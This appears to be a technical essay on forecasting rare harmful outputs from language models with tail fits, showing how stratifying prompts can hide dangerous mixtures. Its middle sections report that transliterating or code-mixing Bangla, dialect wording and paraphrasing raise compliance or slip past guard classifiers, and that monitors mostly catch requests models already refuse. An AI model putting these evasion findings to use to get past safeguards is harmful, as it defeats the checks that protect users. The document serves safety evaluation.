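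Suppose instead that a category with 2% of the traffic contains all the dangerous prompts and an equal number of benign ones.

1. Above the threshold, the category has 0.01 · exp(−6) ≈ 0.000025 of all prompts as benign survivors and 0.01 · exp(−3) ≈ 0.000498 as dangerous ones.
2. Dangerous prompts are therefore 95% of its survivors, and its tail rate is about 1.047.
3. Its line gives 3.42 × 10⁻⁷ at t = 10. The rest of the traffic, all benign, adds 0.02 × 10⁻⁷.
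4. The forecast is too low by a factor of only about 1.3.

Half the prompts in this category are harmless, but few of them pass the threshold. The category's purity matters only among the prompts that pass, and a high threshold makes it much purer among those prompts than in the traffic as a whole.

If one category holds all the dangerous prompts and nothing else, each fitted line follows a straight tail exactly, and the factor is 1.

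| Categories | Lowest category rate | Variance between categories | Log error removed at t = 10 | Factor at t = 10 | Factor at t = 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to danger | 1.83 | 0% | 0% | 57 | 1,600 |
| Two halves, one holding all the danger | 1.71 | 15% | 10% | 38 | 690 |
| 2% of traffic, half of it dangerous | 1.05 | 94% | 93% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Pure | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

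Most of the improvement comes from making the dangerous category small. The factor at t = 10 is about 15 if that category holds 20% of the traffic, 5.9 if it holds 10%, and 2.6 if it holds 5%. These figures assume that no dangerous prompts are sorted into other categories.

A simulation by Haxholli and Lorenzi shows how much separate fits can help when the labels are perfect. They drew values from many distributions with different tail shapes and moved the ones with lighter tails further from zero, so that the highest values in the sample came from them. Fits to the pooled values gave a tail shape of about 4 even when the true shape was smaller. When they fitted 50 of the distributions separately, using the same total number of values, and took the largest estimated shape, they recovered the true shape.

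### The error that remains far out

The approximation with d² can't hold forever, because at long distances the log error grows in proportion to d. Far above the threshold, the slowest-falling part takes over in both sums. True survival falls at the dangerous group's rate, r_d, and the stratified forecast at the lowest fitted category rate, h_min. The log error is then

(h_min − r_d) · d + a constant

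The difference is 0.71 for the two halves, so each further unit of score roughly doubles the underestimation factor. It is 0.83 for a pooled fit, where each unit multiplies the factor by about 2.3, and 0.047 for the narrow category, where each unit increases the factor by about 5%. The difference is zero only if all of a category's survivors are dangerous.

Wilmoth (2005), in *Overview and Discussion of the Social Security Mortality Projections*, describes how the slowest-falling part also comes to dominate in US mortality forecasts. The Social Security trustees set 70 long-run rates of decline, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes and seven causes of death. They held these rates fixed from 2027 onward, yet the projected decline in total mortality kept slowing toward the rate of the slowest-falling cause, because the causes that fell most slowly made up a growing share of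 deaths.

The expert panel on which Wilmoth served thought a gradual slowdown was reasonable, but it recommended projecting total mortality directly and stating the slowdown as an assumption, partly because the trustees' data by cause of death began only in 1979, too recently to support such detailed rates. For people aged 65 to 84, the trustees assumed that cancer mortality would fall by 0.5% a year in the long run. Between 1979 and 1999 it had risen by 0.06% a year for men and 1.13% a year for women.

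A stratified forecast of rare failures depends just as heavily on a few slopes. In the example with two halves, the line for the mixed half accounts for 91% of the forecast at t = 10 and 97% at t = 14. If that slope is wrong, the forecast will be wrong even if the other line fits well.

Hidden mixtures can also reverse the ranking of categories. At t = 3 the mixed half has a tail rate of 1.71, so it looks safer in the tail than a category with a straight tail of rate 1.5. But its rate keeps falling as the benign prompts drop out, and from t ≈ 3.9 it is below 1.5, so the mixed half looks riskier. Vaupel and Yashin discuss a similar reversal in US mortality data, where the reported death rate of black Americans falls below that of white Americans after about age 75. They suggest that differences in frailty within each population may explain part of the reversal, though misreported ages could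 also contribute.

### Why a few classes are enough for a mean but not for a tail

In *The Effectiveness of Adjustment by Subclassification in Removing Bias in Observational Studies* (1968), William Cochran considered comparisons between two groups that also differ in a background variable, as when smokers are older than non-smokers. Sorting people into classes by age and comparing them within each class removes most of the resulting bias. If the background variable is normally distributed and the outcome depends on it linearly, two equal-sized classes remove about 64% of the bias, three remove 79%, four 86% and five 90%. This result might suggest that a handful of categories is enough.

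When the difference between the groups is small, the share of the bias removed equals the share of the variable's variance that lies between classes. For example, cutting a standard normal distribution at its median gives two halves with averages of −0.798 and 0.798. The variance between them is 0.798² ≈ 0.64 and the total variance is 1, so sorting into these two classes removes about 64% of the bias.

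The same rule gives the share of the log error that sorting removes, but for tails it holds only over short distances. If the tail rates among the survivors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.43, the forecast from a pooled fit is too low by a factor of about 90 over seven units. Sorting perfectly by tail rate into five equal classes removes 60% of the log error, instead of the 90% given by the rule, and the forecast is still too low by a factor of about 6.

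Errors inside a class cancel in a mean but not in a tail. For example, a class might contain two equally common groups of survivors, one with a tail rate 0.3 above the class average and the other with a rate 0.3 below it. Seven units out, the first group has 0.12 times the survival that the class line predicts and the second has 8.2 times, so their average is about 4 times the prediction.

Equal-sized classes do even worse when the dangerous group is rare. Suppose the evaluator in the running example ranks all prompts perfectly by danger and cuts the traffic into fifths. The top fifth then contains every dangerous prompt, but also 19 benign ones for each, and the forecast is still too low by a factor of 15. A group that makes up 1% of a population can shift the population's mean by only 1% of the difference between the group's mean and that of the rest, so lumping it with other groups does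 little harm to an estimate of the mean. In the tail, however, the same group supplies nearly all the survivors, so one narrow category drawn around it improves the forecast far more than five large ones.

Sorting people into Cochran's classes also requires knowing each person's value of the background variable. An evaluator can't look up the tail rate of a single prompt, so they have to sort prompts by something visible, which may have little to do with that rate.

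## How language, task and risk labels hide mixtures

Visible labels can fail to isolate dangerous prompts. A label may be too coarse, as when "Bangla" covers several ways of writing the language. It may group prompts by topic rather than risk, as when "consumer complaints" covers both honest and fraudulent requests. Even a label meant to identify dangerous prompts can miss some, because the classifier that assigns it marks them as benign.

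Recent studies have found large differences in failure rates within such categories. They mostly report averages, however, while a forecast depends on tail rates.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets of cases within a labelled class. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look different. A model can do well on the class as a whole but badly on one subset.

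One worrying example is a model that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every positive image above every negative one and 0.5 is no better than chance. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients, even though untreated patients were in more danger.

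Recorded attributes such as age and sex would not have revealed this. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting the data by recorded attributes can't expose differences that nobody recorded, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata developers have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that even a more complete labelling scheme gives no protection against the subclasses its author leaves out.

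Language and task are the recorded attributes of prompts. Software can assign them easily, but nobody chose them for how well they track the tail of the risk scores.

### One language label, several ways of writing

Roughly 250 million people speak Bangla. Online they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) puts the same prompts into all three forms, so any difference in a model's behaviour comes from the form. One prompt asked for help disposing of a corpse. All six language models tested classified it as unsafe in Bangla script, but five classified it as safe when some of the words came from another language.

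The test set contained 1,351 unsafe prompts. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Maverick, Command A+, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and TigerLLM, which specialises in Bangla. The compliance figures below exclude prompts that were merely offensive.

| | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts labelled safe, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
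| Range across models | 36–52% | 38–58% | 49–88% |
| Harmful requests complied with, average | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| Range across models | 24–44% | 23–48% | 18–53% |

The models recognised far fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but on average they didn't comply with more of them. Forecasts depend on compliance, because the elicitation probability measures what a model does, not how it would classify the prompt. Although the average was stable, individual models changed in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 44% of the harmful requests in Bangla script and 53% in Latin letters, while Command A+'s rate fell from 32% to 18%. Command A+ also became much worse at answering offensive prompts that deserved a useful reply, and Kabir and colleagues suggest that it failed to understand the text. Prompts in the same script can therefore be more dangerous for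 one model and less dangerous for another, so categories that suit one model may not suit its successor.

The origin of the prompts made a bigger difference than the script. In Bangla script, the models responded inappropriately to 17% of the prompts from MultiJail, one of the study's six sources, and to 46% of those from BanglaSafe, whose authors drew on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Switching from Bangla script to Latin letters raised the average only from 22% to 32%. Most of the other unsafe prompts were translations or adaptations from English. An evaluator who fills the category "Bangla" with translated prompts could thus miss the group on which the models do worst. (BanglaSafe contributed only 108 test prompts, and software produced the Latin-letter and mixed versions without anyone checking them by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

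The label "English" can be too coarse as well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that refusals fell to near zero when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singlish (Singaporean English), even though the rest of the prompt was in standard English. One label therefore covers very different behaviour, although fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. *Minionese* (2026) warns more generally that models which refuse harmful prompts in English may comply after transliteration or a switch between languages.

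Refusal rates can also mislead by making a language category look safe when the model refuses many prompts of every kind. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. We can infer little from a high refusal rate about how the model responds to the rare prompt it fails to refuse.

These differences don't prove that a pooled fit to the category would be too low. Suppose writing a prompt in Latin letters raised its risk score by one unit. With a tail rate of 2, about 7.4 times as many Latin-letter prompts as Bangla-script prompts would exceed any given high score, but both tails would fall at the same rate. Their mixture would also be a straight line, and a single fit would extrapolate it correctly.

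If Latin letters instead doubled every score, the tail rate would fall from 2 to 1. This is the same difference as between the benign and dangerous groups in the running example, and a pooled fit could be far too low. Both changes would raise the average failure rate, so an evaluator can't tell from the average for each form whether to expect a small error or a large one.

### Task labels when the danger lies in intent

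One of the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used comes from a customer who has missed a shop's return deadline. The customer wants help filing a credit card dispute and admits that this is a trick to get the money back. Someone with a genuine complaint would ask for help with the same task in much the same words. Both prompts would fit in a category called "consumer complaints", or even a narrower one called "credit card disputes". Only the admission distinguishes them, and another user trying the same trick might leave it out.

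This pattern is common enough that developers of safety classifiers train for it. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) include harmless prompts that resemble specific harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* also explains that a language model asked for examples of a broad category of harm tends to produce a few typical kinds, whereas detailed subcategories force it to cover more of the ways the harm can occur. A test set generated from coarse categories may therefore lack some groups.

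Even prompts that are all harmful can reasonably be sorted in more than one way. HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for testing whether models refuse, comes with two schemes. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), one has three categories based on how a model must respond, and the other has seven based on content, such as cybercrime (67 items) and misinformation (65). The copyright category contains the same 100 items in both schemes, but the other categories overlap only partly. Since neither scheme subdivides the other, the ordering of forecasts derived earlier doesn't determine which would give the better forecast.

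Topic predicts some risks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had such potential, compared with a minimal share of those on software, which made up about 40% of traffic. Fitting relationship conversations separately from software ones would therefore keep a large, mostly harmless group out of the fit. But most relationship conversations had no such potential either. The analysis also tracked user conditions that might make harm more likely, such as acute distress or heavy dependence on the assistant, which a topic label doesn't record.

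### The same question in different words

The strongest evidence against relying on topic comes from an experiment that kept the topic fixed. Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 to paraphrase 313 harmful requests, without telling it to make them more effective. It refused four requests related to biosecurity and wrote 25 paraphrases of each of the other 309, or 7,725 in all. The paraphrases generally kept the original meaning.

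Many of the harm probabilities were too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered each model internally to make harmful outputs more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the elicitation probability p, which is the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer to a given prompt.

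Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives results for two of the requests, which Angell and colleagues picked at random.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belittling someone for their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
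| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

On the running example's scale, the last change for Llama-3.1-8B raises the score from about 0.5 to 5.5. The original wording would score far below the threshold of 3, while the rewrite would score among the highest in a test of several thousand prompts.

The smallest estimates are uncertain, since confirming a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² by direct sampling would take hundreds of billions of outputs. The large ones are better supported, because the researchers also drew 100 ordinary outputs per prompt for 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewrites. The corresponding figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons use the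 worst of 25 versions of each request, so they show how much rewording can raise the risk rather than its typical effect.

The experiment shows that there is a limit to how much finer topic categories can help. Even if an evaluator divided "hate speech" into dozens of subjects and each subject into single questions, prompts in the same category would still differ in risk by factors of thousands or millions. In the extreme case where every question has the same mixture of safe and risky wordings, sorting by topic would help no more than sorting by length did in the running example.

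We don't know whether real topics come close to that extreme. A family of wordings, such as slang or formal language, would cause an underestimate if it had a lower tail rate than the rest. A wide range of scores within one question is not in itself a hidden mixture, because even a straight tail covers a wide range. Angell and colleagues used the rewrites to test a forecast for unseen prompts, but they did not compare tail rates between families of wordings. Jones and colleagues' separate forecasts for each question were often accurate, which suggests that variation in wording alone doesn't always bend the tail.

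The experiment also affects how an evaluator should choose prompts for a category. A test with one wording for each of 309 questions covers the subjects well but not the ways users might ask about them. If users phrase the same question in thousands of ways, most of the variation in risk may lie between wordings that the test never includes.

### When a risk label leaks

An evaluator can sort prompts by how dangerous a classifier rates them instead of by topic. This comes closest to the narrow category that reduced the factor in the running example to 1.3. A risk label can still be too coarse. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts for real prompts marked as toxic were too low for all eleven models they tested. Classifiers also miss some of the prompts they are meant to catch.

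Anthropic found such misses in real conversations before 2025. *Clio* (2024) compares the company's safety classifiers with a separate rating of each conversation by a language model. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters of similar conversations. However, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in one cluster of violent and sexual fiction and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play. They also flagged harmless requests for advice on résumés and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. (A missed conversation doesn't imply a harmful answer, since the model could still refuse.)

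The newer results for Bangla show that the share of unsafe prompts a classifier misses can vary widely with the script. Kabir and colleagues tested three guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts. Llama Guard 3 let through 57% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script, PolyGuard 33% and IndicGuard 30%. In Latin letters, PolyGuard let through 60% and IndicGuard 63%. Their own classifier, trained on all three written forms, let through at most 1% in any form, but its training prompts came from the same six sources as the test prompts. A version trained only on Bangla script scored 87 out of 100 on that script and 39 on Latin letters, on a measure that averages performance over four risk levels. A classifier is thus likely to miss the largest share of unsafe prompts in groups that its developers didn't know they had to include.

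To see how leakage affects a forecast, suppose a classifier in the running example flags 2% of traffic and catches 80% of the dangerous prompts. The flagged category then contains dangerous prompts that make up 0.8% of all traffic and benign prompts that make up 1.2%. The unflagged category contains the remaining dangerous prompts, 0.2% of traffic, and the remaining benign ones, 97.8%. The calculation below sets the threshold at t = 3 and the target at t = 10.

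1. The flagged category has 0.012 · exp(−6) + 0.008 · exp(−3) ≈ 0.000428 of all prompts above the threshold. Dangerous prompts are 93% of these, so the tail rate is about 1.07.
2. Its line gives 2.40 × 10⁻⁷ at t = 10, and the true value is 3.63 × 10⁻⁷.
3. The unflagged category has 0.978 · exp(−6) + 0.002 · exp(−3) ≈ 0.002524 of all prompts above the threshold. Dangerous prompts are only 3.9% of these, so the tail rate is about 1.96.
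4. Its line gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 10, and the true value is 9.28 × 10⁻⁸.

In a deployment of a billion prompts, this amounts to:

| Category | Forecast number above t = 10 | True number | Underestimation factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 240 | 363 | 1.5 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 93 | 34 |
| All traffic | 243 | 456 | 1.9 |

The forecast total is too low by less than a factor of two, an error many developers would accept. But the category the classifier labels safe contains a fifth of all prompts above t = 10, while its forecast share is about 1%.

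The total looks tolerable because the flagged category supplies most of it. If the evaluator left out the unflagged category altogether, the total would still be too low by a factor of only 1.9. The evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing about the accuracy of the unflagged forecast by checking the total against later experience.

The error matters when a developer treats the two categories differently. Suppose the developer blocks every flagged prompt. In the remaining traffic, 93 prompts above t = 10 still reach the model, but the forecast is only three, so the developer could wrongly conclude that blocking has solved the problem. Blocking reduces the true number by a factor of about five, not the factor of nearly 90 that the forecasts imply.

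A better classifier reduces the true risk in the unflagged category but hardly changes the forecast for that category. In each row below, the classifier again flags 2% of traffic, and the numbers are for a billion prompts.

| Dangerous prompts caught | Factor for all traffic | Factor for unflagged | Unflagged forecast above t = 10 | True unflagged number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.2 | 54 | 4.3 | 229 |
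| 80% | 1.9 | 34 | 2.8 | 93 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 11 | 2.2 | 25 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 |

A classifier that misses half of the dangerous prompts leaves about 35 times as many unflagged prompts scoring above t = 10 as one that misses 1%, but the forecast only doubles. In every row, benign prompts make up at least 90% of the unflagged prompts above the threshold, so they largely determine the slope.

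These calculations assume that the classifier misses the same share of dangerous prompts at every score, which is probably too optimistic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that every monitor he tested caught a larger share of the harmful requests the model refuses than of those it answers, 1.1 to 6.4 times as large.

In the published figures for Bangla, guards also missed a larger share of the harmful requests that models complied with than of unsafe prompts overall. Without a guard, the six models complied with an average of 35.8% of the harmful requests in Bangla script. With IndicGuard as a filter, 16.5% of the requests both passed the guard and got a harmful answer. IndicGuard therefore missed 16.5/35.8 ≈ 46% of the cases in which a model complied, compared with 30% of unsafe prompts overall. The corresponding rates were 55% and 33%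 for PolyGuard, and 77% and 57% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison is rough because the overall rates also include prompts that were merely offensive.

Suppose the classifier in the running example catches 80% of dangerous prompts near the threshold but only half of those above t = 10. Both fitted lines stay the same, because they depend only on what happens near the threshold. The total forecast is still too low by a factor of 1.9, since moving prompts between categories doesn't change their number. But the unflagged category now contains 229 prompts above t = 10 instead of 93, and its forecast of three is too low by a factor of about 83.

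## How thinner samples can make the stratified forecast worse

With unlimited data and one threshold for every category, sorting prompts can't lower the forecast of a flattening tail. But a real test set is limited, and each category gets only part of it. The running example's test of about 3,390 prompts has ten scores above t = 3 on average, just enough for the Gumbel-tail method to fit one line. An evaluator who sorts those prompts into ten categories must fit ten lines to the same data.

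### Lower thresholds

An obvious way to fit a line to each category is to use its ten highest scores. In a category of 339 prompts, those ten are the top 3%, while the pooled fit uses only the top 0.3%. Each category's line therefore starts at a lower score than the pooled line, and a smaller share of the prompts above that score is dangerous.

The calculation below assumes that the ten categories are the same size and unrelated to danger. It also keeps the earlier simplifying assumption that the evaluator knows the exact value and slope of log S at the threshold, which is now the score that, on average, ten prompts in each category exceed.

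1. Each threshold u satisfies S(u) = 10/339 ≈ 0.0295, which gives u ≈ 1.79.
2. Dangerous prompts are 5.7% of the survivors there, compared with 17% at t = 3, so the tail rate is 1.94 instead of 1.83.
3. The line gives 0.0295 · exp(−1.943 · 8.214) ≈ 3.45 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 10.
4. True survival is 4.56 × 10⁻⁷, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 132.

With a shared threshold, such categories left the factor at 57. Here they more than double it.

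Informative categories can lose their advantage in the same way. When the traffic is split into two halves and the mixed half holds all the dangerous prompts, each half has about 1,694 test prompts, and the threshold in the mixed half falls from 3 to 2.69. Dangerous prompts then make up 23% of the prompts above that threshold instead of 29%, and the half's tail rate rises from 1.71 to 1.77. The forecasts from the two lines add up to 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is too low by a factor of 56. The factor was 38 with a common threshold, so nearly all of the gain from sorting is gone.

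The tangent is a simplification, since the Gumbel-tail method fits a regression line to ten separate scores. The last column of the table shows how much this matters. It gives the result of fitting the line by least squares when the i-th highest of a category's m scores is placed exactly where true survival is i/(m + 1).

| Categories | Factor, all lines starting at t = 3 | Factor, top ten in each (tangent) | Factor, top ten in each (regression) |
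| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (pooled) | 57 | 57 | 26 |
| Ten, unrelated to danger | 57 | 132 | 93 |
| Two halves, one holding all the danger | 38 | 56 | 22 |
| 2% of traffic, half of it dangerous | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The regression errors are smaller because the line also uses higher scores, but the comparison between rows changes little. Ten uninformative categories make the regression forecast 3.6 times worse, and the two halves improve it only slightly. The narrow category still helps a lot, even though it has only about 68 test prompts.

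A short derivation shows when lower thresholds make the forecast worse. Let L = log S. The tangent at u has the value L(u) + L′(u)(t − u) at the target t, and the derivative of this value with respect to u is L″(u)(t − u). If log S is convex, the derivative is positive or zero, so lowering the threshold can only lower the forecast. If log S is concave, lowering the threshold raises a forecast that was already too high. The error grows in both cases. With a hundred uninformative categories, the factor in the running example would be about 185. It can't exceed 200, the value for a line that starts at t = 0.

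Statisticians who analyse data spread over several computers have the same problem. Chen, Li and Zhou (2021), in *Adapting the Hill estimator to distributed inference*, study m machines that can't share their raw data, for example because different insurers own them. Each machine computes a Hill estimate, a measure of how heavy a power-law tail is, from its k highest values, and a central machine averages the estimates. The average depends on km values, and raising k by one adds m more, so with many machines the bias can be large even when k is small. All the machines draw from the same distribution, just as prompts do across categories unrelated to danger. *Distributed Inference for Tail Risk* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions and in large samples, the average agrees closely with a single estimate from the km highest values of the combined data. In the running example, ten noise-free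 tangents at the categories' own thresholds give the same forecast as one tangent at the threshold for the top hundred pooled scores.

The evaluator could instead keep the common threshold at t = 3. Each of the ten categories would then have one score above it on average, and by a Poisson approximation 37% of them would have none. To get ten scores above t = 3 in every category, the evaluator would need ten times as many prompts.

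Using very few scores per category can add its own bias. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the bias when k stays fixed as the data grow. If a tail's departure from a power law is proportional to the fraction of the data used, the formula implies that the averaged estimate has 10% more bias than the pooled estimate for k = 10, and twice as much for k = 1. These figures apply to power-law tails and averaged slopes, so they are only a rough guide for risk scores.

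### Dangerous groups missing from a category

When the threshold is lower, dangerous prompts supply a smaller share of the scores used for a fit. If a category's sample contains no dangerous prompts, the line fitted to it can't reflect them at any threshold.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the probability of a missed group. If a group makes up a share ε of all prompts, the probability that it is absent from m evaluation prompts but present among N deployed ones is

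(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N] ≈ exp(−mε) · (1 − exp(−Nε))

For a large deployment, the second factor is practically 1, so only mε matters. mε is the number of the group's prompts that the evaluator should expect in the test.

Suppose a pooled sample contains three prompts from the dangerous group on average. The probability that it contains none is exp(−3), or about 5%. If the group is spread evenly over ten categories, each category's sample contains 0.3 dangerous prompts on average, and the probability that it contains none is exp(−0.3), or about 74%. On average, about seven of the ten lines describe a category that seems to have no dangerous prompts. The chance that all ten samples contain at least one is about one in 700,000.

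How much stratifying worsens the forecast depends on how widely the group is spread across categories. If all of the group's prompts fall into one category, that category's sample contains three of them on average and misses the group 5% of the time, the same as the pooled sample. Sorting by a label unrelated to danger is again the worst case.

Even when a group is in the sample, its prompts may not score high enough to be used in the fit. With ten categories and ten scores from each, the fits in the running example use an average of 5.7 dangerous prompts instead of 1.7, but also 94 benign ones instead of 8.3. About 57% of the categories have no dangerous prompt in their top ten.

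If a category's sample does include a dangerous prompt, its forecast may be too high. Suppose nine of its ten scores exceed the threshold by 0.5 on average, and the tenth, from a dangerous prompt, exceeds it by 3. The tenth score raises the average excess from 0.5 to 0.75, and a line based on 0.75 puts about 240 times as many prompts above t = 10 as a line based on 0.5. Splitting a rare group thus gives many forecasts that are too low and a few that may be much too high.

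Schwarzer and Niekum describe how the fit changes with mε. When mε is far above k, the number of scores used, the top k scores usually all come from the rare group, and the fitted line describes that group's tail. When mε is around 1, the number of rare prompts in the sample varies by chance from test to test, and the forecast varies with it. Sorting prompts into categories can move a group from the first situation to the second. If a test contains 100 dangerous prompts that outscore all the others, the pooled top ten are all dangerous prompts. If those 100 are spread evenly over 50 categories, each category's top ten contains only about two of them.

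The formula also assumes that the group makes up the same share of prompts in evaluation and in deployment. If the shares differ, the first factor should use the evaluation share and the second should use the deployment share. In a "Bangla" category filled with translated prompts, the evaluation share of prompts about local events may be zero, in which case even a very large sample would not include any.

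Comparing test prompts with deployed ones may not reveal the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum show why with a pair of distributions. The test scores are exponential with rate 1, and the deployment scores are the same except that a share of 2/N is higher by log N + D. The one-in-N deployment score is then at least D units above the test distribution's. For a million deployed prompts and a gap of seven units, their bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 0.00002.

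### Three parts of the forecast error

Not every effect of a small sample lowers the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail method into parts:

forecast score − highest deployed score = rank term + curvature term − missed-group term + remainder

Here the method uses a test of M prompts to forecast a score for a deployment of N prompts. A positive error means the forecast is too high.

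The **rank term** remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. Its unit is the rise in score when prompts become e ≈ 2.7 times rarer, which is 1/r for a straight tail with rate r. In these units, its distribution depends only on k and, in large samples, on the ratio R = N/M. For k = 10, its average values are as follows.

| Deployment size divided by test size, R | Average excess over the highest deployed score | Average excess over the score one prompt in N exceeds |
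| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 2.83 |

At R = 100, when the tail is straight, the average forecast equals the highest score you would expect from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the real one.

Most of this bias comes from the method's estimated survivals. On a logarithmic scale, i/(M + 1) places the top scores too close together and, on average, makes every score seem more common than it is. Both errors raise the line at high scores. The regression adds to the bias by minimising errors in log S rather than in the score, which flattens the line whenever the points don't lie exactly on it. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, these effects add about 1.6 units. But the method reads the line at a rarity of one in N, where the score is about 0.6 units below the average highest score in deployment,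 so the net bias is 1.0. The average bias turns negative only when k is large and the deployment is not much bigger than the test.

The **curvature term** depends on how log S bends near the highest test scores, and it has the same direction as the tangent's error. Using more scores in each fit reduces noise but fits the line to a longer part of the curve. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the error on a curved tail to fall at first as k grows and then rise.

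The **missed-group term** is the highest score among deployed prompts from the missed group minus the highest score among the other deployed prompts. It is zero if the missed group's highest score is lower or if the test included prompts from that group. Neither a larger k nor a generalized Pareto fit reduces this term, because the test scores contain no information about the group.

In large samples, the remainder becomes negligible for smooth tails that approach a straight line, but it can stay large for power-law tails and tails with an upper limit.

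If an evaluator divides the test prompts among categories in the same proportions as the traffic, R is the same in every category as in the pooled sample. Each line then has the same average rank bias in its own units, and averaging over more categories doesn't remove it. The curvature, however, can look smaller after sorting, because each category's highest scores are lower than the pooled ones. In the running example, sorting into ten uninformative categories leaves most of the bend beyond the scores used for the fit. The curvature of log S at the threshold falls from 0.14 to 0.05, even though the forecast gets worse.

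A small error in a score can correspond to a large error in frequency. In the running example, the pooled tangent gives the one-in-2.2-million prompt a score of 7.8 instead of 10, which lowers its elicitation probability from 87% to 66%. An evaluator might accept that error, but the same line underestimates how often prompts exceed t = 10 by a factor of 57. Jones and colleagues saw this effect when they fitted a log-normal distribution for comparison. It moderately underestimated extreme scores, which meant it severely underestimated how often prompts exceed a given level.

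### Noisy slopes don't cancel when forecasts are added

A stratified forecast also has another upward bias because it adds exponentials. Suppose two categories contain only benign prompts, each with a tail rate of 2 and ten scores above t = 3. The true average excess is 0.5, and the standard error of each category's estimate is about 32%. If one category's average is 32% too high, its forecast for t = 10 is 29 times too high. If the other's is 32% too low, its forecast is a tiny fraction of the true value. The errors in the average excess cancel, but the sum of the two forecasts is still about 14 times too high.

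The forecast's exact average can be calculated from the gamma distribution of the mean excess. For this tail, the forecast is on average 37 times too high with ten scores and 2.1 times too high with a hundred. An evaluator with a hundred benign scores above t = 3 can therefore fit one line to all of them with a small bias, or split them into groups of ten and fit ten lines with a large bias.

The average overstates what a single fit usually does, because a few very flat lines dominate it. The median forecast from ten scores is too low, at 0.6 times the true value. But when the evaluator adds up ten categories, at least one of them is likely to have a flat line. In half of all such tests, the category with the flattest line alone makes the total more than 11 times too high.

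Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, deal with similar noise by combining extreme-quantile estimates through a weighted geometric average. They report that ordinary averages had substantially larger bias and variance in simulated and real data. But their combined estimate assumes that all the samples have nearly the same extreme quantiles, and they provide tests of that assumption.

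A stratified forecaster can't make that assumption, because the reason for sorting prompts into categories is that the categories may differ. If nine of ten equal categories each have one prompt above some score and the tenth has 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 101 and the geometric mean is about 2. The geometric mean reduces noise by shrinking the effect of outliers, including those that a dangerous category produces.

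The table combines these effects for a deployment of a billion prompts, comparing entirely benign traffic with the running example's traffic. The evaluator again has 3,390 prompts and estimates each tail rate as one divided by the average excess of ten scores. The forecasts are rough medians, calculated by assuming that the excesses above each threshold are exponentially distributed.

| Traffic | True number above t = 10 | Pooled forecast | Flattest of ten uninformative categories, alone |
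| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All benign | 2 | 1.3 | 53 |
| 1% dangerous | 456 | 12 | 99 |

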